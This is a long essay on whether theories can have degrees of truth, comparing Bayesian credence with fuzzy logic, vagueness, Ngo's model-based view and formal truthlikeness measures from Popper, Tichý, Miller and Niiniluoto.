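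The reader prefers the boundedly rational inductive agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). For each decision, such an agent holds an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.8 and brings in 0.5 loses 0.3, so one that regularly promises too much runs out of money and stops winning. The reader points out that the agent doesn't have to run a hypothesis that is broke, whereas Garrabrant's algorithm has to take every trader into account every day.

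Wealth has a clearer role here, but it still isn't a degree of truth. A hypothesis whose promises are exactly right only breaks even, apart from an allowance the agent pays to hypotheses. The agent also tests a hypothesis only by following its advice, so a true theory about something that affects no decision might never make any money.

### Byrnes's noisy ruler

Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same resemblance between theories and traders. In a comment on the post, he suggests keeping Solomonoff induction as the ideal, but assuming that the true hypothesis has separate parts for separate subjects. The whole is too complicated to find at once, so scientists must work on one part at a time. A law such as the conservation of energy leaves most questions unanswered because it is only one part. Byrnes would then add the assumption that scientists can measure complexity only with an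 "extremely noisy ruler", and would judge methods like Garrabrant induction by how close they come to the ideal despite that noise.

The difficulty of measuring a theory's length is a good explanation of why advance predictions count for more than fits to old observations. Suppose scientists can estimate the length only to within 20 bits. If a theory fits an old observation that otherwise had a probability of one in a million, its author might have added the 20 bits needed to fit it without anyone noticing. The author could not have done this for an equally improbable result that the theory predicted in advance. If scientists could measure length exactly, both successes would count equally.

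Another reader replied that simplicity matters only as a guide to how well a theory would have predicted data its author hadn't used, so scientists should measure that predictive accuracy directly. Statisticians can do this by fitting a model to some of the data and testing it on the rest. This is harder with a theory a person thought up, because people can't forget data they already know. Einstein, for example, knew about Mercury's orbit while he worked on general relativity.

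Byrnes's proposal allows partial hypotheses, but he doesn't explain how to score one part of a hypothesis while the others are missing, which specialists and betting markets do. The proposal also helps less with theories that are only nearly true. Even if the true hypothesis divides neatly into parts, Newton's theory at best approximates one of them, and scientists would still need a way to measure how closely. Byrnes says he hadn't thought about the idea very hard.

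## Degrees of truth compared with uncertainty, vagueness and approximation

Ngo's proposal still needs an account of what a degree of truth is, because neither a trader's wealth nor the length of a program measures how close a theory is to the truth. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* starts with everyday statements that seem neither quite true nor quite false. They fall short of plain truth for different reasons, and a number from 0 to 1 suits some of them much better than others.

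### Four examples

A coin lies under a cup. The statement that it landed heads is already true or false, and lifting the cup will show which. Until then, a credence of 0.5 describes your uncertainty.

If someone calls a 28 kg dog large, you could measure the dog and compare it with every other dog in the country and still not know whether "large" is right. The word is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary.

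If someone says a shop is 500 metres away and it is really 520, the words are clear enough, but the figure is only approximate.

The fourth example comes from David Chapman, a former AI researcher who writes about the limits of formal reasoning. In a dialogue on the page *purpose of meaning* of his website, Meaningness, one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks and can't see any, because the water is in the cells of an eggplant. Chapman writes "It depends" about whether the answer was true. The answer was true for a chemist and false for someone who wanted a drink.

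| Statement | What is still open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | A fact about the coin | Lifting the cup |
| The 28 kg dog is large | Where "large" begins | No measurement of the dog |
| The shop is 500 metres away | Whether 20 metres matters | Knowing what the figure is for |
| There is water in the refrigerator | What counts as water here | Knowing what the person wants |

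A credence is the right number for the coin. For the dog, a number can at least record a ranking, since a 28 kg dog is a better example of "large" than a 20 kg one. Demski suggests that each context then sets its own threshold. A kennel might count a dog as large if the degree of truth is above 0.5, and an airline if it is above 0.3. But it is hard to justify giving the 28 kg dog 0.6 instead of 0.7.

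A tolerance, like the one for the Earth's radius, suits the shop example better than a degree of truth. To turn an error of 20 metres into a degree of truth, someone has to decide how fast truth declines as the error grows, and a pedestrian and a pipe-layer would decide differently. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Ngo's essay that the error of an approximation has units of distance, not units of truth.

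A single number works worst for the eggplant, because 0.5 would be wrong for both the chemist and the thirsty person. A probability doesn't help either, because someone who has looked inside the refrigerator has no uncertainty left, as Chapman points out in Meaningness' *sort of truth*. The statement is both sort of true and sort of false, each with a probability of nearly 1. He adds that nobody has built a usable logic with values like "officially true" or "basically false". In Meaningness' *Rationalism’s responses to trouble*, he separates such cases, which depend on a purpose, from gradual ones, such as a rotting eggplant, where there is no definite moment when it stops being an eggplant.

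Ngo proposes interpreting the scale so that it also covers context. Statements that are true in almost any sense, such as "there is air in my refrigerator", would be at the top, and statements that are false in almost any sense would be at the bottom. Wentworth replies that this measures how much a statement depends on context but does not identify what is worth knowing, namely which context matters and how people work it out.

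Ngo himself raises a further problem, which is that the scale would not distinguish false sentences from nonsense if both get a 0. "There is a tiger in my house" is false, while "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence made famous by the linguist Noam Chomsky, is nonsense. Negating the first gives a true sentence, but negating the second still gives nonsense. Ngo concedes that putting so many things on one scale may be an oversimplification.

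### The rules of fuzzy logic

Logicians have nevertheless worked out systems in which truth comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces the name to Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets, in which an object can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski had already published a logic of this kind in 1930. If $A$ has the truth value $x$ and $B$ has the truth value $y$, the basic rules are

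$$\text{not } A:\ 1-x \qquad A \text{ and } B:\ \min(x,y) \qquad A \text{ or } B:\ \max(x,y)$$

Suppose "the dog is large" has a truth value of 0.6. Then "the dog is not large" has a value of 0.4. "The dog is large and not large" takes the smaller of the two values, 0.4, and "the dog is large or not large" takes the larger, 0.6. A contradiction can have a value as high as 0.5, when the original statement has a value of 0.5. In probability theory, a contradiction always has probability 0 and "$A$ or not $A$" always has probability 1, however uncertain anyone is about $A$.

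Łukasiewicz's logic also has a second, stronger "and", with the value

$$\max(x+y-1,\ 0)$$

On this rule, "large and not large" has a value of 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, as in probability theory. Logicians added this stronger "and" partly because relying on a half-true assumption twice may be worse than relying on it once. If $A$ has a value of 0.9, then "$A$ and $A$" has a value of 0.9 on the minimum rule but 0.8 on the stronger one. The treatment of contradictions therefore depends on which "and" is used, and is not the deepest difference between fuzzy logic and probability.

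The deeper difference, which an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry emphasises, is that fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the values of $A$ and $B$ determine the value of "$A$ and $B$". The probabilities of $A$ and $B$ don't determine the probability of "$A$ and $B$" in this way. Suppose $A$ is "this coin landed heads", with a probability of 0.5. The probability of "$A$ and $B$" is 0.5 if $B$ is the same statement, 0 if $B$ is "this coin landed tails", and 0.25 if $B$ is "a separate fair coin landed heads". For Pollock's two propositions, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, Łukasiewicz's two rules for "and" give 0.6 and 0.3, the highest and lowest values that the probability axioms allow.

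Truth-functionality makes calculation easy, but it is hard to defend for vague words. If Rex and Fido both weigh 25 kg, and "large" is true of each to degree 0.5, then "Rex is large and Fido is large" seems about as true as either half alone. "Rex is large and Fido is not" seems plainly false, because the dogs are the same size. But each sentence joins two statements that are both true to degree 0.5, so any truth-functional rule must give the two sentences the same value. The minimum rule gives both 0.5, and the stronger rule gives both 0.

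One way to interpret a degree of truth is as the share of voters who accept a statement. If 60 of 100 voters call the 28 kg dog large, its value is 0.6. By itself, this interpretation produces probabilities, because no consistent voter would accept "large and not large". One can recover the minimum rule by giving each voter a fixed level of scepticism and requiring all their judgments to be consistent with it. The 40 least sceptical voters then accept both "large" and "not large". People could use words this way, but it isn't obvious that they use "large" this way.

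Fuzzy logic is more attractive as a treatment of the sorites paradox, the standard puzzle about vagueness. A 40 kg dog is large. If a dog is large, then a dog that weighs one gram less is surely large too. Repeat this 30,000 times and a 10 kg dog is large. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "if $A$ then $B$" has the value

$$\min(1,\ 1-x+y)$$

so it is fully true only when $B$ is at least as true as $A$. If the value of "large" falls steadily from 1 at 40 kg to 0 at 10 kg, each one-gram step is true to degree 1 − 1/30,000. Each inference can then lose 1/30,000 of the truth, which is too little to notice. After 12,000 steps the value is down to 0.6, and after 30,000 it is 0.

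A Bayesian can get the same numbers by supposing that "large" has an exact but unknown cut-off, equally likely to be anywhere between 10 kg and 40 kg. The probability that a 28 kg dog is large is again 0.6, and each step has only a 1 in 30,000 chance of being the false one. The Bayesian also handles Rex and Fido correctly, giving a probability of 0.5 that both are large and 0 that only Rex is. But the Bayesian has to believe that, at some weight, one more gram makes a dog large. Fuzzy logic avoids that claim, but it assigns an exact degree of largeness to every weight, which is not much easier to believe.

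### The Earth as a sphere

Ngo doesn't recommend fuzzy logic as it stands, because he thinks it has few of the attractive properties of classical logic. His more distinctive argument is that sentences are the wrong things to grade. It uses three statements:

1. The Earth is a sphere.
2. Every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre.
3. Every point on the surface of the Earth is equally far from the Earth's centre.

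The first is mostly true, and the second is true by definition. The third follows from them, but it seems ridiculous because it implies that there are no mountains. So a nearly true statement has a logical consequence that seems plainly false.

This is as much a problem for fuzzy logic as for probability. If the first statement has a value of 0.9 and the step from it to the third is fully valid, then by Łukasiewicz's rule for "if" the third must also have a value of at least 0.9. The probability axioms put the same limit on credences.

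One could reply that the third statement is nearly true too. Even counting mountains and ocean trenches, every point on the Earth's surface is 6,371 km from the centre, to within about 0.3%. People just read "equally far" more strictly than "sphere". Ngo would accept much of this, because he thinks that rewording a statement in logically equivalent terms can change the context people read into it, and so the degree of truth they give it.

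Ngo's conclusion rests on more than wording, however. The ground on a perfect sphere is level everywhere, so a spherical model of the Earth can't help anyone choose where to ski. The model's distances from the Earth's centre are wrong by a fraction of a percent, but its slopes can be wrong by 45 degrees or more. A small error in one quantity can imply a large error in another, so whatever degree of truth we give "the Earth is a sphere", we can't safely give the same degree to everything that follows from it.

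A reader of the essay suggested replacing the vague claim with precise ones that are either true or false, such as that the Earth has a closed surface or that all its points lie within a stated percentage of a given radius. Ngo answered with the example of someone with two models of the Earth, a sphere and an ellipsoid, which are wrong in different ways. Scientists do test precise implications of such models, but he thinks they mostly do so to find a new model that combines the strengths of both, not to choose between the old ones.

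### Grading models instead of sentences

Ngo's remedy is to give degrees of truth to whole models. Philosophers of science distinguish the syntactic view, on which a theory is a set of sentences such as axioms, from the semantic view, on which it is the set of structures that satisfy them. Ngo illustrates this with the axioms of a projective plane:

1. Any two points lie on exactly one common line.
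2. Any two lines meet at exactly one point.
3. There are four points of which no three lie on the same line.

Many different structures satisfy these axioms. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A mathematician can study that structure directly instead of deducing sentences from the axioms.

On the semantic view, statements about what holds inside a model are separate from statements about how the model relates to the world. "In the spherical model, every point on the surface is equally far from the centre" is exactly true, and ordinary logic applies to it. Degrees apply only when someone compares the model with the Earth, as in "the spherical model is closer to the truth than the flat one", so the claim that mountains don't exist needs no degree of truth of its own.

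Ngo's second reason for preferring models is that people can't put most of what they know into sentences. Their sense of a friend's personality, or of how liquids flow, is far richer than anything they could write down. A neural network can also encode a great deal about the world in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but a weight of 0.3 doesn't imply that anything in the world has the value 0.3. Wentworth replies that such knowledge is richer than people know how to express in sentences, but not inexpressible, and that degrees of truth wouldn't help anyone express more of it.

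Another reader objected that models are made of propositions. A computer program is a string of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is a proposition. If people understood the world through differential equations, each equation would be a proposition too. Since mathematics consists of propositions, anyone who really gave up propositions would also have to give up formal theories of models.

Ngo replied that he would keep propositions for describing models, but not for describing complicated parts of reality. The useful claims about those parts have the form "this model fits this situation well", and he thinks such claims are almost never entirely true or entirely false. He then noticed that most models come with a way to read off features of the world, which is a difficulty for his position because it produces propositions about reality, such as "the real temperature is about the same as the temperature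 in the model".

He therefore suggested a middle course between two extremes. At one extreme, every unit of thought is a precise claim about reality, and any of these units can be combined. At the other is Solomonoff's scheme, where a program is connected to reality only through its predictions, and its parts can't be combined with those of other programs. He described the middle course only loosely, but it fits the way scientists use the spherical model of the Earth, since they take the Earth's size from the model and the Earth's slopes from another source.

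### Hidden variables for meaning

Wentworth agrees with Ngo that people should think in terms of large models, but he thinks they can do this within Bayesianism. In his version, every probability belongs to some model of the world, and the model can include hidden variables, which nobody observes directly, such as what a speaker meant. When a friend says that a dog is large, the sentence, the conversation and the friend's later explanations are all evidence about what the friend meant.

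In Ngo's counterexample, a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. It is unclear whether humanity would count as extinct if people had edited their genes until they were a new species, become computer programs, or all been frozen to await revival. If the friend never thought about these cases, there is no fact about whether the prediction covered them. Similarly, in the shop example, an error of 10 km is clearly too much and an error of 1 metre is clearly acceptable, but examining the speaker's brain need not reveal an exact limit.

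Wentworth accepts that complete knowledge of the physical world might leave the variable uncertain, and argues that Bayesian mathematics allows this. He compares it to temperature in a simple model of a gas, in which the velocities of the particles follow a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the temperature $T$. Someone who knows every velocity still has a spread of credence over $T$. With $N$ independent velocity components, the relative width of that spread is roughly

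$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}$$

which is about 8% for 100 particles moving in three dimensions and less than 0.1% for a million. The particles are the whole world of the model, so there is nothing left to learn that would narrow it.

The comparison shows that such uncertainty is mathematically consistent. It is a less convincing account of what the number means, because no observation could show that someone with a credence of 0.9 about the friend's meaning was better calibrated than someone with a credence of 0.6.

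In a later review of his essay, Ngo answered that vagueness and uncertainty differ because uncertainty obeys the laws of probability and vagueness doesn't. If Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 to allow for vagueness, and treats the definition of a sphere as certain, he must also give at least 0.8 to the clearly false statement "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre".

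Wentworth has a good reply available, which is that the word "sphere" must keep the same meaning throughout the argument:

| Meaning of "sphere" | The Earth is a sphere | All points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre | The same is true of the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly round | False | True | False |
| Roughly round | True | False | False |

If we have a credence of 0.85 that "sphere" means roughly round, the three statements get credences of 0.85, 0.15 and 0. These credences are coherent, and the absurd statement rightly gets 0. Ngo expected clever workarounds like this and doubted that any would address the core issue.

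He is right about at least part of it. The 0.85 in this reply describes how people use the word "sphere", not how round the Earth is. An ellipsoid fits the Earth better than a sphere does, and a Bayesian who worked this way might well give "the Earth is an ellipsoid" a higher credence. But the gap between the two credences would depend on how strictly people use the words, and it could change if usage changed, even if the Earth did not. Hidden variables can therefore account for vague words and context, but they help little in grading the theories that Ngo most wants to grade.

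Another commenter proposed the more practical answer of asking the speaker to be more precise. The statement only needs to be precise enough that any remaining vagueness doesn't affect a decision. Demski agreed that this is useful but doubted that it fully addresses the problem. The speaker may have nothing more precise to offer, because people also think in vague concepts such as "bald" and "chair".

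Ngo has suggested another way to distinguish uncertainty from vagueness. In his account, uncertainty arises within a fixed way of using language, whereas vagueness arises when people could still vary which language they use, either to coordinate with one another or to coordinate different parts of a single mind. He hopes to formalize this distinction but has not done so.

### The Liar paradox

Demski's own defence of graded truth comes from logic. Anyone who can think about whether their beliefs are true can form the sentence "This sentence is false", which is known as the Liar. If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. With degrees of truth, the sentence has a value $v$ that must satisfy

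$$v = 1 - v$$

so $v$ is 1/2 and the contradiction disappears.

Adding 1/2 as a third truth value isn't enough, because "This sentence is either false or half true" still has no consistent value. If its value is 0 or 1/2, the sentence is correct, so its value should be 1. If its value is 1, the sentence is wrong, so its value should be 0. Demski instead allows every value from 0 to 1 and requires the value of a claim about truth to change continuously with the truth value it describes. A consistent value then always exists, for the same reason that Garrabrant and colleagues could always find prices for sentences about their own prices.

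Another reader asked about "This sentence is less than fully true". Taken literally, the claim jumps from fully true to fully false when the sentence's value $v$ reaches 1, so the continuity requirement rules it out. Demski replied that one can only approximate it. For example, if "less than fully true" has the value $\min(1,\ 10(1-v))$, the sentence has a consistent value of 10/11, or about 0.91. A steeper function gives a value closer to 1, but no continuous function can separate full truth from every value just below it.

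Demski accepts that this may look like a trick. He defends it by treating truth as a vague notion, following the philosopher Hartry Field, whose book *Saving Truth from Paradox* links the Liar paradox to vague words such as "bald". Statements that use "all" and "some" cause a further problem, because infinitely many continuous functions can combine into one with a sudden jump. Field has a fix, which Demski calls rather complex.

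This is a serious argument that a language able to describe its own truth needs more than two truth values, but Ngo needs more than that. The Liar gets 1/2 because of its structure, not because it describes something half correctly, and nothing in the argument would give general relativity a higher value than Newton's theory. One commenter agreed with Demski about self-reference but expected the result to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes.

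### Two meanings of "model"

Kaarel, another reader of the essay, objected to the semantic view itself. In mathematical logic, a model is a mathematical structure together with a rule that determines what each symbol of a language refers to. But a scientist's model is usually a situation the scientist already understands and uses to think about one they don't. Suppose you know the angle of the sun at your location throughout the day and want to work out how far you are from the North Pole. You might picture a fixed point of light and a rotating ball with a dot on it, then solve the problem for the ball.

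A logician's model is complete and static. Every term refers to something definite, and the structure contains no rules of inference. A scientist's model is more like a game with certain permitted moves, or a program that takes a situation as its input, and it may not even be consistent. Kaarel suggests that physicists' handling of infinities in quantum field theory may be an example, where the moves give good answers even if no mathematical object obeys all the rules.

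Kaarel also gives an example of how people improve such a model. To estimate how often two prime numbers differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, one might treat divisibility as random. A number $n$ has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, so one might guess that the chance that neither $n$ nor $n+2$ is a multiple of 3 is 4/9. But the two events aren't independent. Of any three consecutive values of $n$, only one meets both conditions, so the correct figure is 1/3. The mathematician corrects the model by accounting for this dependence, without assigning a degree of truth to any sentence.

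Kaarel allows that with both kinds of model, people look for an object with certain key properties. But the objection weakens the support that Ngo takes from logic. A logician's structure either satisfies a set of axioms or doesn't, so the mathematics behind the semantic view contains no degrees of truth. Degrees of truth would have to come from comparing the scientist's model with the world, and logic doesn't provide that comparison.

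Ngo has said that this criticism deserves a substantive reply, and that he is unsure whether explaining models through mathematical logic was a good idea. In the same review, he called it a mistake to begin the essay with fuzzy truth values, because readers thought he was mainly defending them. He now considers most formal accounts of them "pretty useless". He says his main point was that epistemology should work with models, and that it is then hard to avoid giving those models something like degrees of truth, even if nobody yet knows exactly how.

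This is a better position than the one most of his critics attacked, since it no longer depends on what "large" or "water" means. But it still doesn't imply that a model's closeness to the truth is a single number. A street map of a town shows every junction but no hills, and a relief map does the opposite. To rank them, someone has to decide how much a missing hill matters compared with a missing junction.

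## Formal measures of closeness to the truth

Around 1960, the philosopher of science Karl Popper tried to rank false theories without deciding which of their errors matter most. He thought that scientific theories were probably all false, but that science made progress anyway. Both can be right only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. For example, the solar system has eight planets, so "there are nine planets" is false, but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness or verisimilitude.

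Truthlikeness differs from the truth values of fuzzy logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise and false, but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" would have a higher value in fuzzy logic, although it gives a much worse idea of his height. Truthlikeness also differs from probability. "There are at least zero planets" is certain, but far from the whole truth because it leaves almost everything open.

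### Popper's definition

Popper compared theories by their consequences, which are the statements that follow logically from them. On his definition, theory $A$ is closer to the truth than theory $B$ if:

- every true consequence of $B$ is also a consequence of $A$;
- every false consequence of $A$ is also a consequence of $B$; and
- $A$ has a true consequence that $B$ lacks, or $B$ has a false consequence that $A$ lacks.

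This definition works well for true theories. If tomorrow will be hot and rainy, "hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "hot". But in 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, under it, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

Tichý's weather example shows the problem. Suppose tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. Theory $A$ is "cold, rainy and windy", and theory $B$ is "cold, dry and windy", so $A$ should be closer to the truth. $A$ has the true consequence "rainy", which $B$ lacks. But $A$ also has the false consequence "rainy and cold", which $B$ lacks, so $A$ fails Popper's second condition. $B$ has the false consequence "dry", which $A$ lacks, but it also has the true consequence "if it is cold, it is dry". (Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and tomorrow won't be cold.) $A$ lacks this true consequence,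 so it fails Popper's first condition too.

Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the general proof in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let $A$ and $B$ be any two false theories, and let $f$ be a false consequence of $A$.

1. Suppose $A$ has a true consequence $a$ that $B$ lacks. Then "$a$ and $f$" is false, and it follows from $A$. If it also followed from $B$, so would $a$, but $a$ doesn't. $A$ therefore has a false consequence that $B$ lacks.
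2. Suppose instead that $B$ has a false consequence $g$ that $A$ lacks. Then "if $f$ then $g$" is true because $f$ is false, and it follows from $B$ because $g$ does. If it also followed from $A$, then $g$ would too, since $f$ follows from $A$. But $g$ doesn't. $B$ therefore has a true consequence that $A$ lacks.

Any advantage $A$ has over $B$ thus comes with a disadvantage. The definition also implies that no false theory can be closer to the truth than "it will rain or it won't", because that statement has no false consequences.

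Popper replied that a precise mathematical definition wasn't necessary, a reaction that Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing. He was also tempted to compare theories only by their true consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), anyone could then improve a false theory by adding to it, however absurd the addition. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

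Some philosophers still compare consequences but count only the relevant ones. "Rainy" might count for theory $A$ and "cold" against it, while "rainy and cold" wouldn't count, because it only combines the other two. The proof doesn't apply to this approach, but somebody has to specify which consequences are relevant.

### Counting errors

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen separately proposed measuring the similarity between the actual world and the possibilities a theory allows. In the weather example, the simplest measure of distance is the number of features a forecast gets wrong. "Cold, rainy and windy" has one error, "cold, dry and windy" has two, and "cold, dry and still" has three.

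These forecasts are complete, because each allows only one of the eight possible combinations. A partial hypothesis such as "hot" allows several, so it needs a rule for combining their distances. Tichý and the philosopher Graham Oddie take the average:

| Claim | Errors in the possibilities it allows | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 |
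| Hot or cold | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 |

A claim can score badly on this measure by being wrong or by leaving too much open. The false claim "hot, rainy and still" scores the same as the true claim "hot" and higher than the empty claim "hot or cold". The measure suits Ngo's purposes much better than dividing a prior does, because it puts partial and full hypotheses on the same scale, and one claim's score doesn't reduce another's.

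Philosophers disagree, however, about whether to average the distances. Hilpinen's own rule uses only the nearest and furthest possibilities, and never ranks a false theory above a true one. Newton's theory is false, so the rule places it no closer to the truth than a true but empty claim. Ilkka Niiniluoto's rule combines the nearest distance with the sum of all the distances, and the more informative of two true claims always comes out closer to the truth.

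Averaging doesn't guarantee this. "The number of planets is 8 or between 10 and 20" has an average error of 6.4. "The number of planets is 8, 19 or 20" is also true and rules out more, but its average error is 7.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this kind of ranking. "Between 10 and 20" is closer to the truth than "19 or 20", and it would be strange if adding "or 8" to both reversed the order. This argument is convincing if someone has to guess from the numbers that remain, but less so if further evidence will soon rule out the wrong ones, since the more informative claim leaves fewer of them to rule out.

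In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, Oddie (2013) proves that these disagreements can't be settled by keeping the best parts of each approach. Any account that combines a strong version of the similarity approach with the central demands of either competitor has the same defect as Popper's definition.

Learning something true can move a person further from the truth. Suppose you believe that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and you learn that there are more than 7. You conclude that there are 100. Since there are actually 8, your average error has risen from 46.5 to 92, even though you reasoned correctly from true information.

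### Miller's translation

Miller's most influential objection to counting errors is that the count depends on the language. Suppose some forecasters keep the word "hot" but replace "rainy" and "windy" with "Minnesotan", which means both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan", which means both hot and windy or neither.

Weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, so it is also Minnesotan and Arizonan. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" describes weather that is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, while "cold, dry and still" describes weather that is both.

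| Forecast | Errors | Translation | Errors after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

With the new words, the best and worst forecasts have swapped places, even though nobody has changed a prediction. We can't reject the new words for having complicated definitions, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is just as complicated.

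The same thing can happen with ordinary quantities. Suppose the day's high is 20°C and its low is 10°C. One forecast is 23°C and 13°C, and another is 21°C and 8°C. The total error is 6 degrees for the first forecast and 3 for the second. Meteorologists also describe a day by its mean temperature and its range, which are 15 and 10 degrees here. The first forecast implies a mean of 18 and a range of 10, for a total error of 3. The second implies a mean of 14.5 and a range of 13, for a total error of 3.5. The second forecast is therefore closer to the truth when measured by high and low, but the first is closer when measured by mean and range, and both are ordinary ways to describe a day's temperature.

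### Replies to Miller

The most popular reply is that some features are more basic than others. Its supporters say these features carve reality "at the joints". On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are genuine features of the weather, while "Minnesotan" is an artificial combination. According to the philosopher David Armstrong, science has to find out which features are genuine, and the basic terms of the best physical theory are the best guess.

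This makes closeness to the truth harder to estimate. If you learn only that tomorrow will be rainy, and you count errors in the ordinary language, you can conclude that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two forecasts differ only about rain. If the Minnesotan language were the right one, however, "cold, dry and windy" would be closer whenever the weather turned out to be hot, rainy and windy. Defenders could look for evidence about which features are basic, such as whether they cause things, and assign probabilities to the possible answers.

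I would be surprised if anyone really doubted that "rainy" is more natural than "Minnesotan". 

The reply is much less convincing for the temperatures, because a high and a low are no more basic than a mean and a range. Similarly, physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities.

Tichý replied in 1978 that the two languages don't describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary language, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ in only one feature. Their supposed translations differ in all three features, so they aren't neighbours. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Oddie developed this geometrical argument in 1987.

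The argument is valid, but its premise has the awkward implication that two groups of forecasters could read the same instruments, expect the same cold rain and pack the same coats, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a realist would still have to hold that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others, which returns to the first reply.

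Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, defines truthlikeness relative to a language and lets the investigator choose the target to suit the problem. People with different purposes can therefore rank the temperature forecasts differently, just as the navigator and the climate scientist chose different spheres. This is probably the most workable reply, but like Vassend's interpretation of probability, it means giving up a degree of truth that depends only on the theory and the world.

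Some rankings of theories don't depend much on the choice of measure. If one theory's predictions are exactly right and another's are wrong, the first is closer to the truth on any sensible measure. General relativity may be close enough to this ideal that it would still rank above Newton's theory under most changes in the language used to state them. It is much harder to say how large the gap between them is.

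### Expected truthlikeness

Nobody can count a theory's errors without knowing the truth. In 1977 Niiniluoto proposed estimating its closeness instead, by averaging over the possible truths and weighting each by its credence:

$$\mathbf{E}TL(A \mid e) = \sum_i TL(A \mid C_i)\, P(C_i \mid e)$$

Here $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the complete possible answers to a question, $e$ is the evidence, and $TL(A \mid C_i)$ is how close theory $A$ would be to the truth if $C_i$ were true.

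Suppose you learn from a reliable source that tomorrow will have exactly two of three features (hot, rainy and windy), and you have a credence of 1/3 in each possible pair. Let a forecast's closeness to the truth be the share of the three features it gets right.

| Forecast | Credence | Closeness if cold, rainy, windy | Closeness if hot, dry, windy | Closeness if hot, rainy, still | Expected closeness |
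|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.56 |

The forecasts "hot, dry and windy" and "hot, rainy and still" also have an expected closeness of 0.56. So the forecast that is certain to be false has the highest score. Each of the others might be exactly right but will probably have two errors.

This is a good answer to the argument that we can't use credences to judge whether general relativity is better than Newton's theory. A physicist can have a credence of 0 in both and still expect general relativity to be much closer to the truth. The scores don't have to sum to 1, so Newton's theory can also score well above Aristotle's, and adding a slightly improved version of general relativity to the list doesn't lower the original's score. This approach is compatible with orthodox Bayesianism, since it assigns credences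 to possible truths, which are either true or false, and degrees of closeness to theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* points out that we already reason this way about known falsehoods, since "there are seven planets" has a probability of 0 but is as close to the truth as a false answer can be.

However, Miller's problem also affects the estimate. Counting errors in the Minnesotan language, with the same credences, lowers the expected closeness of "hot, rainy and windy" to 0.44 and leaves the other three forecasts at 0.56. "Hot, rainy and windy", which has a credence of 0, therefore drops from first to last.

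The formula also requires a probability distribution over complete possibilities, which is what Ngo hoped to avoid. To estimate how close general relativity is to the truth overall, a physicist would need a list of theories of gravity that might be true, a credence in each, and the distance of general relativity from each. The catch-all cannot fill gaps in the list, because nobody can measure general relativity's distance from an unformulated theory.

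However, the possibilities only have to be complete answers to a particular question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extending the likeness approach to first-order and higher-order frameworks* explains that a question divides all possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. For a single measurable quantity, such as the rotation of Mercury's orbit, each complete answer is a number, and astronomers can get their credences from measurements. The requirement is much harder to meet for a whole theory.

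Suppose things can have or lack three properties, so there are eight possible kinds of thing, and the question is which kinds exist. At least one must exist, so there are 255 complete answers. If the prior is spread equally over them, as in a system devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, the posterior eventually concentrates on the answer that includes only the kinds observed so far. As long as every existing kind eventually turns up, the expected closeness of any claim to the truth approaches its actual closeness. Philosophers have worked out this convergence in detail only for simple languages like this one.

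### Rewarding credences that are nearly right

If closeness to the truth matters for theories, it seems it should matter for credences too. Someone who is certain that there are nine planets is better informed than someone who is certain that there are nine billion. But the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, gives both people the same score if every answer to the question counts equally, because it adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values. Popper's definition has a similar problem, since any two complete false answers have equally many true consequences and equally many false ones.

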